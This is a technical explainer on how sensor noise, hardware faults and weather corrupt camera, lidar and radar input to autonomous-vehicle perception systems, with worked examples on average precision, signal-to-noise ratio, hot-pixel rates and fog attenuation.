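# Sensor noise and sensor failures as sources of corrupted input to autonomous vehicles and robots

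## How a camera or other sensor feeds a perception system

Autonomous vehicles and mobile robots use sensors to measure their surroundings, and software called the perception system to turn those measurements into information the machine can act on, such as the presence of a car ahead, a kerb or a stretch of free road. Accidental causes such as fog, a scratched lens, an overheated circuit or a lost packet of data can corrupt the system's input and so limit the accuracy of its output.

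The sensors relevant here are exteroceptive, meaning they measure the world outside the machine, whereas a wheel-speed sensor or gyroscope measures the machine itself. Road vehicles mostly carry four types of exteroceptive sensor. A camera records the light arriving from each direction as a grid of coloured pixels. The image is rich in detail, but software has to estimate distance from it. A lidar (light detection and ranging) sensor typically sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A radar sends out radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 gigahertz in cars, and measures the distance, direction and speed of whatever reflects them, though with much less spatial detail. An ultrasonic sensor times the echo of a sound pulse to measure the distance to nearby objects, which makes it useful for parking.

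*All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) separates passive sensors, which only receive energy, from active sensors, which emit energy and measure what comes back. An ordinary camera is passive and depends on the light in the scene, whereas a lidar or radar is active and needs its own signal to return.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from a research car whose camera takes ten images of 2448 by 2048 pixels every second, or about 50 million pixels. The same car has a 128-beam lidar that scans ten times a second and a radar that scans four times. No person inspects these frames as they come in, so unless software detects a problem with one, the vehicle drives on regardless.

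### From lens to planner

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, divide a vehicle camera into five parts: the lens, the body that houses the electronics, the colour filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor (ISP). They then describe how each part can fail.

Light from the road first passes through the lens, which focuses it. Gravel thrown up by another car can crack the lens. The camera still delivers images at the normal rate, but each one has a line or a more complicated pattern across it.

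The colour filter sits behind the lens. The light-sensitive cells of an image sensor, called photosites, measure only brightness, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of tiny colour filters. In the usual layout, the Bayer filter, each two-by-two block of photosites has two green filters, one red and one blue. If the filter does not work properly, every later stage receives the wrong colours.

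The image sensor is a silicon chip with an array of photosites. Each is typically a few thousandths of a millimetre across, according to *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017). A photosite builds up an electrical charge in proportion to the light that hits it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. A photosite that stops responding leaves a dead pixel, a black dot in the same place in every frame. One dead pixel probably does little harm, but several hundred may.

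The sensor chip outputs a raw image in which each pixel holds a value for a single colour. The image signal processor (ISP) turns this into a normal picture. It estimates each pixel's two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. It also reduces noise, sharpens edges, corrects lens distortion and compresses the result. If demosaicing fails, the output is a coarse mosaic with a green cast, because half of the colour filters on the sensor are green.

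A data link then carries the finished image to the vehicle's computer, and a frame can arrive late, arrive in pieces or not arrive at all. Possenti and colleagues' software, which adds artificial faults to recordings, models the crash of a camera driver by repeating the last good frame. The repeated frames look harmless because they are sharp and well exposed, but they are out of date. Engineers often protect a link with a checksum, a short number computed from the data that changes if a bit changes. A frozen frame has all its bits intact, so it would pass this check unless the message also carried a frame counter or timestamp. *CD2* (2019), a proposal for guarding images inside cars, starts from a second limit of checksums, which is that image processing alters pixel values on purpose, so a checksum cannot show whether the processing has wiped out a pedestrian.

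The image then goes to a detection model, normally a neural network, which returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The model can miss a pedestrian if a raindrop on the lens covers half of the person.

The tracker links the boxes that show the same object in successive frames and estimates the object's speed, so it needs frames in the right order and with the right times. The fault software of Possenti and colleagues delays camera frames by one to eight frames, which is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, so a tracker that treats the delayed frame as current can place a stationary obstacle ahead about 11 metres further away than it is.

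In the last step, the planner chooses a path and a speed based on the tracked objects. Even when it works as designed, it can brake hard for an object that does not exist or keep going towards one that is no longer tracked. Some newer designs merge several of these steps into one network that goes from pixels to a driving decision, which leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to check.

### Faults, failures and scores

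Possenti and colleagues take their terms from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. An error is a difference between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. For a dead pixel, the fault is the broken photosite and the error is a zero where the correct value might be 140. This error need not cause a failure if the detector still finds every car. Which term applies also depends on the level of description. A camera that sends nothing has failed, but its failure is a fault at the level of the whole car, which may still work as intended if another sensor covers the same view.

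Authors do not keep to this usage. Fog does not break the sensor, so strictly it is not a sensor fault, but Possenti and colleagues explicitly stretch the word to include it. Ceccarelli and Secci call nearly everything on their list a failure, including rain on the lens. Anyone comparing counts of "faults" or "failures" between papers has to check what each count includes.

Researchers mostly measure the effect of corrupted input by counting detections. A detection is a hit if its box matches a real object and a false alarm if it does not. A real object without a matching box is a miss. Precision is the share of boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. A detector that reports only high-scoring boxes will have good precision but poor recall, and one that reports low-scoring boxes too will have good recall but poor precision, so neither ratio means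 much alone.

Average precision (AP) combines them. Ceccarelli and Secci use the version that belongs to KITTI, a public collection of street images from the German city of Karlsruhe with labelled boxes around the objects. For cars, a box has to overlap the labelled one by at least 70% to count. The score averages precision over 40 evenly spaced levels of recall:

AP = (1/40) × [p(1/40) + p(2/40) + … + p(40/40)]

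Here p(r) is the detector's highest precision at any recall of r or more, or zero if its recall never reaches r. In an invented example with four cars, the detector draws five boxes. The results for the boxes, from highest score to lowest, are as follows.

| Box | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hit | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 2 | hit | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
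| 3 | false alarm | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 4 | hit | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 5 | false alarm | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |

The detector makes three hits, two false alarms and one miss. The best precision is 100% for the 20 recall levels up to 50%, 75% for the next ten, and zero for the last ten, since the detector never finds the fourth car. AP is therefore (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.75) / 40, or 68.75%.

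If a blurred lens shifts the second box until it overlaps its car by only 65%, the box counts as a false alarm, the car counts as a miss, and AP drops to 37.5%. If the detector had drawn no box there, AP would be slightly higher, at 41.7%, yet a vehicle that has to brake is surely better off with a slightly misplaced box than with none. So although AP is a good way to compare a detector's results on clean and damaged images, it is a rather poor guide to how dangerous the difference is.

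### Why a network answers whatever its input

A neural network learns from examples, and its test accuracy holds for input that resembles them. Input that differs from the training data is called out-of-distribution. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) distinguish five kinds: objects of a class the network never learned, small deliberate manipulations, gradual shifts such as a change in contrast or brightness, noise, and what they call anomalies.

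Noise and anomalies are the two kinds of corrupted input that come from bad sensing. Sensor noise comes from small sensor faults or environmental interference and degrades a reading but leaves its content recoverable, as in a grainy image. Semantic corruption, which Ferreira and colleagues call an "anomaly", damages the input so much that it no longer supports a correct answer, as in a black frame or an image with scrambled pixels.

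A neural network usually returns an ordinary-looking output even when its input is odd, because of how it computes that output. An image classifier first computes one raw score for each class it was trained to recognize. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities always add up to 100%. A network trained to recognize cars, pedestrians and cyclists will therefore divide 100% among those three classes even for a black frame, unless its designers add a "none of these" option.

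The network can also give one class a very high probability. The softmax turns raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 into a probability of 79% for the first class, and multiplying all three scores by five raises it to 99.99%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that a similar effect occurs generally in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), as many are. These units pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, so the network's raw scores are made of flat pieces joined at bends. If the input moves far enough in one direction, it passes the last bend. Beyond that point the raw scores change in a straight line, the gaps between them widen, and the softmax pushes the top class towards 100%. Under a mild condition, this holds for almost every direction.

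The proof requires input that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. The 2018 paper acknowledges this, while noting that its technique can still produce confident answers on images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that high confidence in a brightened handwritten digit is hardly a mistake, because it is still the same digit, and that deep networks can filter out much of the input that lacks the features they learned. On that account, confidence carries information because it reflects how strong and how familiar the features in an image are. But a damaged image is not guaranteed to receive low confidence, and Ferreira and colleagues stress that networks can be wrong at 100% confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score outgrows all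 the others far from the training data. This addresses the case in the proof but does not settle what happens with a dirty lens.

Unlike a classifier, an object detector can return an empty list. But an empty list is also the correct output for an empty road, so a planner cannot use it to distinguish a clear street from a failed camera.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested twelve vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in sentences, on driving questions. They gave the models clean images, images with 15 types of corruption that included camera crashes, lost frames and bit errors, and no image at all. The models often gave plausible answers in every condition, and their scores without any image were comparable to those with clean ones. Although they could have reported the problem in their answers, they mentioned the corruption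 only when asked about it directly.

Part of this result reflects the tests more than the models. In the question set that Xie and colleagues started from, "going straight" was the right answer to about 79% of the questions on the car's next movement, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored well. They rebalanced the answers for their own benchmark but favoured questions that GPT-4o could already answer, and some of those may be guessable from the text. The models are also well over a year old now, and newer ones may do better on the same questions, though a fluent answer would still be no evidence that the camera was working.

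### What kinds of evidence there are

Sensor physics predicts how large an error to expect in a sensor's raw output at a given light level or temperature. Weather tests, in fog chambers or on the road, show how real rain or fog affects sensors, but only for the devices and conditions tested. Fault analysis lists what can break but seldom how often; Ceccarelli and Secci lacked the data to attach credible risk ratings to their list. Experiments on recorded images measure the exact drop in AP, but the damage is usually artificial and the detector's output cannot affect the next frame. Closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's decisions affect what it senses next, can show a camera fault leading to a crash, though mostly in simulation. Tests of runtime monitors measure how often a monitor catches bad input and how often it raises an alarm over good input. Investigations of failures in service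 are the only direct proof of harm outside the laboratory, but each covers one case and rarely includes a count of the journeys on which the same fault had no effect.

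## Where noise in a camera image comes from

A camera in perfect working order still gives slightly different numbers each time it photographs the same scene. Standard 1288 of the European Machine Vision Association (EMVA, 2021) sets out how to measure this variation and models the signal's path through the sensor. Some of the photons (particles of light) that hit a photosite release electrons in the silicon. Random errors enter at several points before the sensor outputs a number, and all of them are easiest to count in electrons.

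### Random noise and the signal-to-noise ratio

Photon shot noise comes from the light itself. Photons arrive at random, so the number that lands during an exposure varies even under a perfectly steady lamp. The count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so the typical deviation is the square root of the mean. A photosite that collects 10,000 electrons on average is typically off by 100, or 1%, while one that collects 25 is typically off by 5, or 20%. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) points out that even a perfect sensor would have this noise.

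Dark current is a small flow of electrons that heat frees in the silicon, even without light. Their number grows in proportion to the exposure time. The camera can subtract the average number but not the random variation around it, which also follows a Poisson distribution.

Read noise comes from the circuits that convert and amplify the charge, and its size does not depend on scene brightness. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) traces part of it to the transistor that passes on each photosite's voltage. The transistor's output can jump randomly between levels, which produces occasional errors much larger than a bell curve would predict.

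These errors are independent, so their variances add up. If S is the number of signal electrons, D the number of dark electrons and r the read noise in electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is:

SNR = S / √(S + D + r²)

EMVA's own formula also has a small term for rounding. The table applies the formula to a bright and a dark part of a scene, with a read noise of 3 electrons. The lower two rows show the same camera after heat has multiplied its dark current by 16.

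| Signal S | Dark electrons D | Noise √(S + D + 9) | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 100.1 | about 100 |
| 25 | 5 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 100.4 | about 100 |
| 25 | 80 | 10.7 | 2.3 |

In the bright case, nearly all the noise is shot noise, and a better sensor would hardly help. In the dark case, a perfect sensor with no dark current or read noise would reach an SNR of 5 instead of 4, so most of the problem is too little light. Halving the light in the dark case to 12.5 electrons lowers the SNR from 4.0 to 2.4. At about 4.3 electrons the SNR is 1, which EMVA defines as a camera's detection limit.

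A longer exposure gathers more light at night, but a moving vehicle's camera can lengthen it only a little before the image blurs. At 50 kilometres an hour, the vehicle travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Raising the gain (the ISO setting on a consumer camera) brightens the image but amplifies most of the noise along with the signal.

A large object can still be detected when each pixel has an SNR of only 4. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes gives 25 electrons per pixel and the road behind gives 30. The difference of 5 is smaller than its random error of about 9, so comparing two single pixels is nearly useless. Averaging over 100 pixels on each side cuts the error to 0.9, and the pedestrian then stands out clearly. Noise therefore first impairs the detection of small and distant objects, which a fast vehicle needs to detect early.

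As the table shows, heat matters little by day but a lot in the dark. An earlier release of EMVA 1288 described dark current as doubling each time the temperature rises by a fixed number of degrees. The 2021 release specifies measurements instead, because many modern CMOS sensors (the usual type of image sensor) no longer follow such a simple rule. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* drops dark current as a separate term, on the grounds that newer cameras for photography suppress it well. That is reasonable for those cameras, but a vehicle camera can spend an afternoon behind a windscreen in the sun, so its dark current needs measuring at the temperatures it will reach.

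### Fixed patterns, rounding and how to measure them

Fixed-pattern noise, unlike shot, dark and read noise, stays the same from one frame to the next. Each photosite has a slightly different dark signal and sensitivity, so every photograph of an evenly lit grey wall has the same faint texture. EMVA calls this nonuniformity and considers "noise" misleading for something that does not vary in time. If sensitivity typically differed by 1% between photosites, the error at 10,000 electrons would be 100 electrons, as large as the shot noise, and the SNR across the image would fall from 100 to 71.

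Averaging several frames reduces random noise but not the fixed pattern. Manufacturers can measure the pattern and correct for it if it does not change as the camera warms up or ages. According to EMVA, gradual changes across the chip do little harm to image quality, but regular row and column patterns disrupt many image-processing operations.

The final conversion to whole numbers adds quantization noise, a rounding error with a typical size of 0.29 of a step. If 10,000 electrons fill the range of a 12-bit converter, which has 4,096 levels, one step is 2.4 electrons and the typical error is 0.7 electrons, which is small compared with a read noise of 3 electrons. With only 8 bits, or 256 levels, one step would be 39 electrons, and a signal of 25 electrons would mostly be recorded as 0 or 1. Finished images usually have 8 bits per colour, but the image signal processor (ISP) reduces the rounding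 error in dark tones by giving them a larger share of the 256 levels.

EMVA's method for measuring a camera takes two images of an evenly lit surface at each of many brightness levels. Subtracting one image from the other removes the fixed pattern and leaves the random noise. Plotting the variance of this noise against brightness gives a straight line. The line's slope is the gain (how much the output number rises per electron), and its height at zero light gives the dark noise, which includes r. Manufacturers certify their own results and may publish data for a typical camera, a single tested camera or a guaranteed minimum, as long as they say which, so two data sheets are not always comparable.

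The straight line appears only in raw data. According to *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras*, the 2021 release added a second, more general method because a growing number of cameras process their images before delivering them. The IEEE's P2020 project deals specifically with image quality in vehicle cameras, and it also covers flicker, which a test under steady light cannot reveal.

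### Hot and dead pixels

Unlike a dead pixel, which stays dark, a hot pixel is a photosite with an unusually high dark current, so it appears as a bright dot that gets brighter with longer exposures. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Improved correction for hot pixels in digital imagers*, call hot pixels the main defect of digital cameras and report that they accumulate at a nearly constant rate over a camera's life. *Image Degradation due to Interacting Adjacent Hot Pixels* attributes them to cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space. If that is right, a car's cameras develop hot pixels whether the car is parked or moving.

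Sensors with smaller pixels develop hot pixels much faster. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, fitted a curve to the number of new defects per year per square millimetre. For CMOS sensors, this number is proportional to pixel size to the power of −3.07 times the ISO setting to the power of 0.5. Halving the pixel width gives 8.4 times as many defects per square millimetre. A sensor with the same number of pixels needs only a quarter of the area, so it would develop about 2.1 times as many defects in total. Raising the ISO setting fourfold doubles the count, presumably because amplification makes weak defects visible. For CCD sensors, an older design, the exponents are −2.25 and 0.69.

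*Hot Pixel Behavior as Pixel Size Reduces* found that smaller pixels produced more weak hot pixels at all ISO settings and more strong ones at the high settings a camera uses at night. It also found that pixels that get stuck at a bright value during use are a type of hot pixel.

It is uncertain how far these rates apply to vehicles, because *Tradeoffs in Imager Design with Respect to Pixel Defect Rates* (Chapman, Leung and colleagues, 2010) drew on laboratory measurements of 21 digital single-lens reflex cameras and 10 phone cameras, none of them built for a car. Small pixels and high gain probably make defects more common in vehicle cameras too, but the exact rates may differ.

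A conventional repair replaces a hot pixel's value with one estimated from its four nearest neighbours. The repair requires a list of hot pixels, and a list made in the factory gradually goes out of date. A missed hot pixel affects more than one pixel of the finished image, because the ISP estimates each pixel's missing colours from neighbouring photosites, a step called demosaicing. In its simplest form, demosaicing adds half of a hot red photosite's excess to the red value of each of the four directly adjacent pixels and a quarter to each of the four diagonal ones, so one defect becomes a red blot three pixels wide. JPEG compression can spread the error further, because it represents each block of eight by eight pixels as a sum of wave patterns and then simplifies that sum.

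*What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?* (Coelho Silva Meneses, 2021) found that the damage spreads much more widely when two hot pixels lie within the same square of five by five pixels. This happens surprisingly often because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of hot pixels. As a rough illustration, in the five-megapixel camera whose recordings Possenti and colleagues used, about 540 randomly scattered hot pixels would give an even chance that at least one lies among the 24 pixels around another, although only about one pixel in 9,300 would be defective.

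EMVA lets the user decide how far a pixel must deviate to count as defective. It notes that people usually cope well with a few odd pixels, but some algorithms do not.

### Stripes, timing errors and lost data

Banding shows up as parallel horizontal or vertical lines. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) attributes it to uneven high-speed readout, which shifts the voltage of a whole row or column at once. Ceccarelli and Secci observe that the lines are easiest to see in dark areas.

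Electromagnetic interference can produce similar stripes. A motor, a power converter or a badly shielded cable can induce small voltages in the camera's circuits. Very little interference is enough to affect the image, because a single electron changes the sensor's voltage by only a fraction of a millivolt. The sensor reads its rows at a regular rate, so interference that also repeats at a regular rate forms stripes, which drift up or down the image if the two rates do not match. Ceccarelli and Secci expect a severe electrical fault, such as an overload that overheats the conductors, to stop the images altogether in most cases.

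Rolling-shutter distortion occurs even in cameras that are working as designed. Most CMOS sensors expose and read their rows one after another. If going through all the rows takes 20 milliseconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 centimetres between the first row and the last. A lamp post that fills the height of a side camera's image will lean by that amount. Vibration makes straight edges look wavy for the same reason. Global-shutter sensors avoid this distortion by exposing all their rows at once.

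LED lamps cause a different timing problem, because many of them flash faster than the eye can follow. For example, a traffic light might flash 100 times a second and be on for 2 of every 10 milliseconds. In bright daylight a camera may expose for only 1 millisecond, which catches part of a flash about 30% of the time. At ten frames a second, the light flashes exactly ten times between frames, so every frame falls at the same point in the cycle. A red light can then look switched off in frame after frame until small differences in timing shift the pattern. Each of these frames is sharp and well exposed, and the SNR may be excellent. Some sensors avoid the problem with longer exposures at lower sensitivity, but this increases motion blur.

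Errors on the data link corrupt pixel values that the sensor measured correctly. In an uncompressed 8-bit image, one wrong bit changes a pixel by 1 to 128 levels, depending on the bit's position. In a compressed image, the decoder uses earlier bits to interpret later ones, so one wrong bit can scramble everything up to the next point where decoding restarts.

Possenti and colleagues list packet loss and out-of-order frames among their software faults. A lost packet typically removes a run of lines. Depending on the receiver, the gap may become a black strip, the rest of the image may move up, or the previous frame's lines may stay in place. Old lines are the hardest to notice, because a strip a tenth of a second old fits almost perfectly into a slow scene. Possenti and colleagues also point out that public driving data sets with difficult conditions mostly cover bad weather, so researchers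 have few real recordings of internal faults to compare with artificial ones.

### Damage from lidar

A lidar on one vehicle can permanently damage a camera that looks into its beam. In May 2025 the owner of an iPhone 16 Pro Max published a video in which coloured specks appear on the screen as he films the roof-mounted lidar of a Volvo EX90 (PetaPixel, *Lidar Lasers on Volvo SUV Fries Smartphone Camera Sensor*, 2025). The specks vanished when he zoomed out because the phone had switched to another lens with its own undamaged sensor (Ismail, *Volvo EX90's Lidar Sensor Will Fry Your Phone's Camera*, 2025).

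Volvo's website warns people not to point a camera directly at the lidar, and a representative told Ismail that the laser could damage a camera's sensor, especially in close-ups. The EX90's lidar uses a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres. This is safer for the eye than shorter infrared wavelengths, so the laser can be more powerful, but a camera lens can still concentrate the beam on a few photosites. A telephoto lens usually has a wider opening than a wide-angle one and collects more of the beam.

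Ismail presumes, without testing it, that the wide-angle lenses of reversing cameras protect them. Ceccarelli and Secci list bright lines caused by lidar among camera failures, but left them out of their experiments because they consider them very rare. The video and Volvo's warnings are good evidence that a car's lidar can damage a phone camera at close range, but they do not show how often, if ever, traffic exposes a vehicle's own cameras to enough laser light to harm them.

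### What the image signal processor does to noise

Noise reduction in the ISP works mainly by averaging. The average of nine neighbouring pixels has a third of the random error of one pixel, which would raise the SNR in the dark example from 4 to 12. But a detail only one pixel wide loses most of its contrast. Better filters average only pixels that seem to belong together, so they have to distinguish faint edges from noise. An error either erases a real detail, such as a distant cyclist's leg, or keeps a random cluster of bright pixels, which the sharpening step then strengthens into a false edge.

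Demosaicing adds to the false texture, because an error in one photosite also enters the estimated colours of its neighbours. Fine grain in the raw data can become coarse coloured blotches in the finished picture. *ELVIS* (2025), a method for analysing video in the dark, leaves such effects out of its noise model because they differ with every camera's ISP. EMVA's linear method excludes images that have been demosaiced, denoised or sharpened, because it assumes that each pixel's error is independent of the others.

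The ISP can also fail outright. Besides the coarse, greenish mosaic that failed demosaicing leaves, Ceccarelli and Secci describe the following failures:

- If noise reduction fails, the grain of the raw data stays in the image.
- A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and chromatic correction removes the effect. Without this correction, edges have coloured fringes, mostly purple, and look slightly blurred.
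- If sharpening fails, the boundaries between light and dark areas become less distinct.
- If the correction of a wide-angle lens fails, objects have the wrong proportions, or the image freezes at that stage.

Possenti and colleagues add faulty white balance, which tints the whole image too warm or too cool. A person could still recognize most of these images. Only failed noise reduction leaves the random grain that people usually think of as noise.

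All this makes it hard to simulate camera noise realistically. A common shortcut is to add Gaussian noise, a random number drawn from a bell curve of constant width, to every pixel of a clean image. This is clearly wrong for raw data, because the real noise varies with brightness. In the worked cases, it is 100 electrons in the bright area and 6 in the dark one. Adding noise of 100 electrons everywhere would completely obscure the dark area, while using 6 would leave the bright area almost perfect.

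The mismatch is smaller in finished images than this comparison suggests, because the ISP applies a tone curve that compresses bright values and stretches dark ones. If the curve were an exact square root, the noise would be nearly constant, at 0.50 and 0.62 units in the two cases. But Gaussian noise has other shortcomings in a finished image. It has no stripes or blotches, since each pixel gets an independent error. Adding it to a sunny picture also leaves the colours and contrast of a sunny scene, while a real photograph with that much grain would normally come from a dark one. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* and *ELVIS* are more realistic because they add up separate models of shot noise, read noise, banding and quantization. These models still describe the sensor's output, which has to go through an ISP to produce a realistic finished image.

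### Direct photon counting

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has claimed that the company's cars can see in glare and darkness because they use "direct photon count". According to the news site Teslarati, he told investors that the ISP's processing makes an image look washed out when a camera points at the sun.

In a sensor built from single-photon avalanche diodes (SPADs), one photon can set off a burst of current large enough to count. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that CMOS technology allows an array of SPADs to be built on one chip. Counting pulses would remove most of the read noise, but the shot noise and dark counts would remain. For a signal of S = 25 and a dark count of D = 5, removing all the read noise would raise the SNR only from 4.0 to 4.6.

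The technology blog KOCPC gives a more modest reading of a May 2026 post by Musk that mentions "photon count reconstruction". It takes the post to mean that Tesla's neural network receives raw sensor values that have bypassed the ISP. An ordinary image sensor measures the total charge in each photosite, not individual photons, but dividing the raw value by the gain gives an estimate of the number of electrons, and from that of the number of photons. "Photon count" would therefore be a loose but understandable name for raw data.

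Raw data often has more levels than an 8-bit image, and it keeps faint differences that noise reduction or the tone curve might remove. If the ISP washes out a picture taken against the sun, bypassing it would recover the detail. But once a photosite has collected all the charge it can hold, more light doesn't change the raw value either. Stray sunlight reflected onto the sensor by the lens also adds photons, with their own shot noise, and the raw data includes them too. In the dark, S, D and r are the same whether or not an ISP processes the data afterwards.

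Tesla has not disclosed enough to show which reading is correct. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the company asked NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, to keep a presentation on direct photon counting secret. According to the letter, the presentation covers camera hardware and software, how the technology processes data, and data points from situations with poor visibility. Among other details, Tesla has not disclosed which processing steps remain between the sensor and the network, or how many objects the system detects with and without them. Musk's post of May 2026 shows an ordinary colour image next to the "reconstruction", in which houses, trees and vehicles are easier to make out. Both pictures were prepared for people to look at, so the comparison shows a difference in processing, but not whether the sensor counts single photons.

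## What fog, rain, glare and dirt do to cameras, lidar and radar

Fog, rain, glare and dirt alter light or radio waves before they reach a sensor's electronics, so even a sensor with no internal noise would receive corrupted input. The effect of fog is the easiest to calculate, because a simple formula describes how fog weakens light with distance.

### How fog weakens light

Fog droplets scatter some of the light travelling from an object to the camera. They also scatter daylight from other directions into the camera, which lays a grey veil over the image. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use the standard model of both effects, Koschmieder's law:

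I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−b × d)

In fog, a camera receives brightness I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t = exp(−bd) is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. Here d is the distance in metres and b is the extinction coefficient, the rate at which fog removes light from a beam. Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = (J − A) × t, so an object's contrast with the fog behind it shrinks by the factor exp(−bd).

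Contrast falls with distance d as exp(−bd). Visibility, V, is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so b = ln 20 / V, or about 3/V. At 60 metres visibility, b is 0.05 per metre, and an object 40 metres away keeps exp(−2), or about 14%, of its contrast.

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fog multiplies its power by exp(−2bd). At 40 metres, about 2% of the power gets through, provided the fog weakens the laser's infrared light as much as visible light. The echo also weakens with distance because the light spreads out, as it does in clear air.

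| Distance at 60 m visibility | Contrast left for a camera | Power left for a lidar pulse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 61% | 37% |
| 20 m | 37% | 14% |
| 40 m | 14% | 2% |
| 60 m | 5% | 0.25% |

By day, 14% of the contrast can be enough to make out a car. Suppose the fog gives each photosite 10,000 electrons and a dark car would give 4,000 in clear air. At 40 metres the difference between car and fog is about 810 electrons, and the shot noise is about 100. Software could recover the car's outline by stretching the contrast, but without that step a detector trained on clear images may miss it. At 120 metres the difference is 15 electrons, which is too small to detect in a single pixel. At night, a camera that relies on its own vehicle's headlights does worse because the light crosses the fog twice, like a lidar pulse, and the droplets reflect some of it straight back.

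### False lidar returns in fog

In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019, first presented in 2018), Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter tested four then-current lidars in a fog chamber belonging to Cerema, a French public institute. The chamber is 30 metres long and can produce droplets with a mean diameter of 2 or 6 micrometres, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which describes a camera test there. An instrument continuously measured how much light the fog let through. A person moved square panels of known reflectivity along the chamber to find the greatest distance at which each lidar still detected them.

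When visibility was below 40 metres, none of the four lidars could detect even a panel that reflected 90% of the light from 25 metres away. Two of them, both Velodyne models, had a specified range of 120 metres for a target that reflects 80%. The panels faced the sensors and were wet, which may have made them shinier, so Bijelic and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. A car that reacts within half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour.

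The lidars also reported a cloud of false points around the vehicle. Droplets close to the sensor reflect little light, but that light loses little strength over the short distance back. A lidar that keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse may therefore record a droplet and discard the car behind it. Keeping the last echo instead recovered more of the true points, since it usually comes from something solid. One Velodyne model adjusted its laser power automatically and ran at an average level of 5 out of 7 in bad weather, presumably because the strong early echoes made the control software lower the power. Better settings and multiple echoes together added only a few metres of range.

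Newer hardware has the same difficulty. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) used a lidar that counts single photons to record the complete returning signal, whereas most lidars output only its two or three strongest peaks. They parked cars 10 to 20 metres away and blew artificial fog into the gap. In recordings where the cars' echoes kept 40 to 70% of their clear-air strength, the car produced the strongest peak for only 26% of the laser rays aimed at it, and one of the three strongest for 66%. In recordings where the echoes kept less than 40%, the figures were 12% and 35%.

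A drop to half strength would rarely hide a car at 15 metres in clear air, so most of the loss in the milder group must come from competing echoes. The detector adds to the problem because a single-photon element briefly cannot register anything else after it registers a droplet. The complete signal may still contain the car's echo, but Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published results on how often software can find it. They used a machine to make a dense, local cloud of fog, and they list natural fog and other lidars as future work.

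A different laser wavelength might help, but only if the change is large. Bijelic and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which the loss in dense fog did not depend on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nanometres. That supports the 2% estimate above for the common 905-nanometre lidars. *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) reports that a lidar using a much longer, mid-infrared wavelength resolved a steel target 1.62 metres away through laboratory fog, in which a 1,550-nanometre lidar recorded only noise. Because the distance was so short, the result is still weak evidence of how the lidar would perform on a road.

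### Rain, snow and wet roads

Fog blocks far more light than rain containing the same amount of water. A litre of water in droplets 6 micrometres wide has about 170 times the total cross-section of a litre in drops 1 millimetre wide. A single raindrop or snowflake can still return a lidar pulse if it is close to the sensor, and the lidar then reports a point in empty air. The point is usually gone in the next scan, which helps software filter it out, but a filter that is too strict will also delete thin or distant objects that return only a few points.

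Lidar tests in artificial rain disagree more than one would expect from the physics. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare several in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*. In most, the lidar recorded fewer points on the target and weaker echoes as the rain increased. Choe and colleagues found weaker echoes but hardly any change in the number of points, which depended mainly on distance and angle. Montalban and colleagues found that the number of points fell and then partly recovered at 120 millimetres an hour, the heaviest rain they tested. They attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and distribution of the drops.

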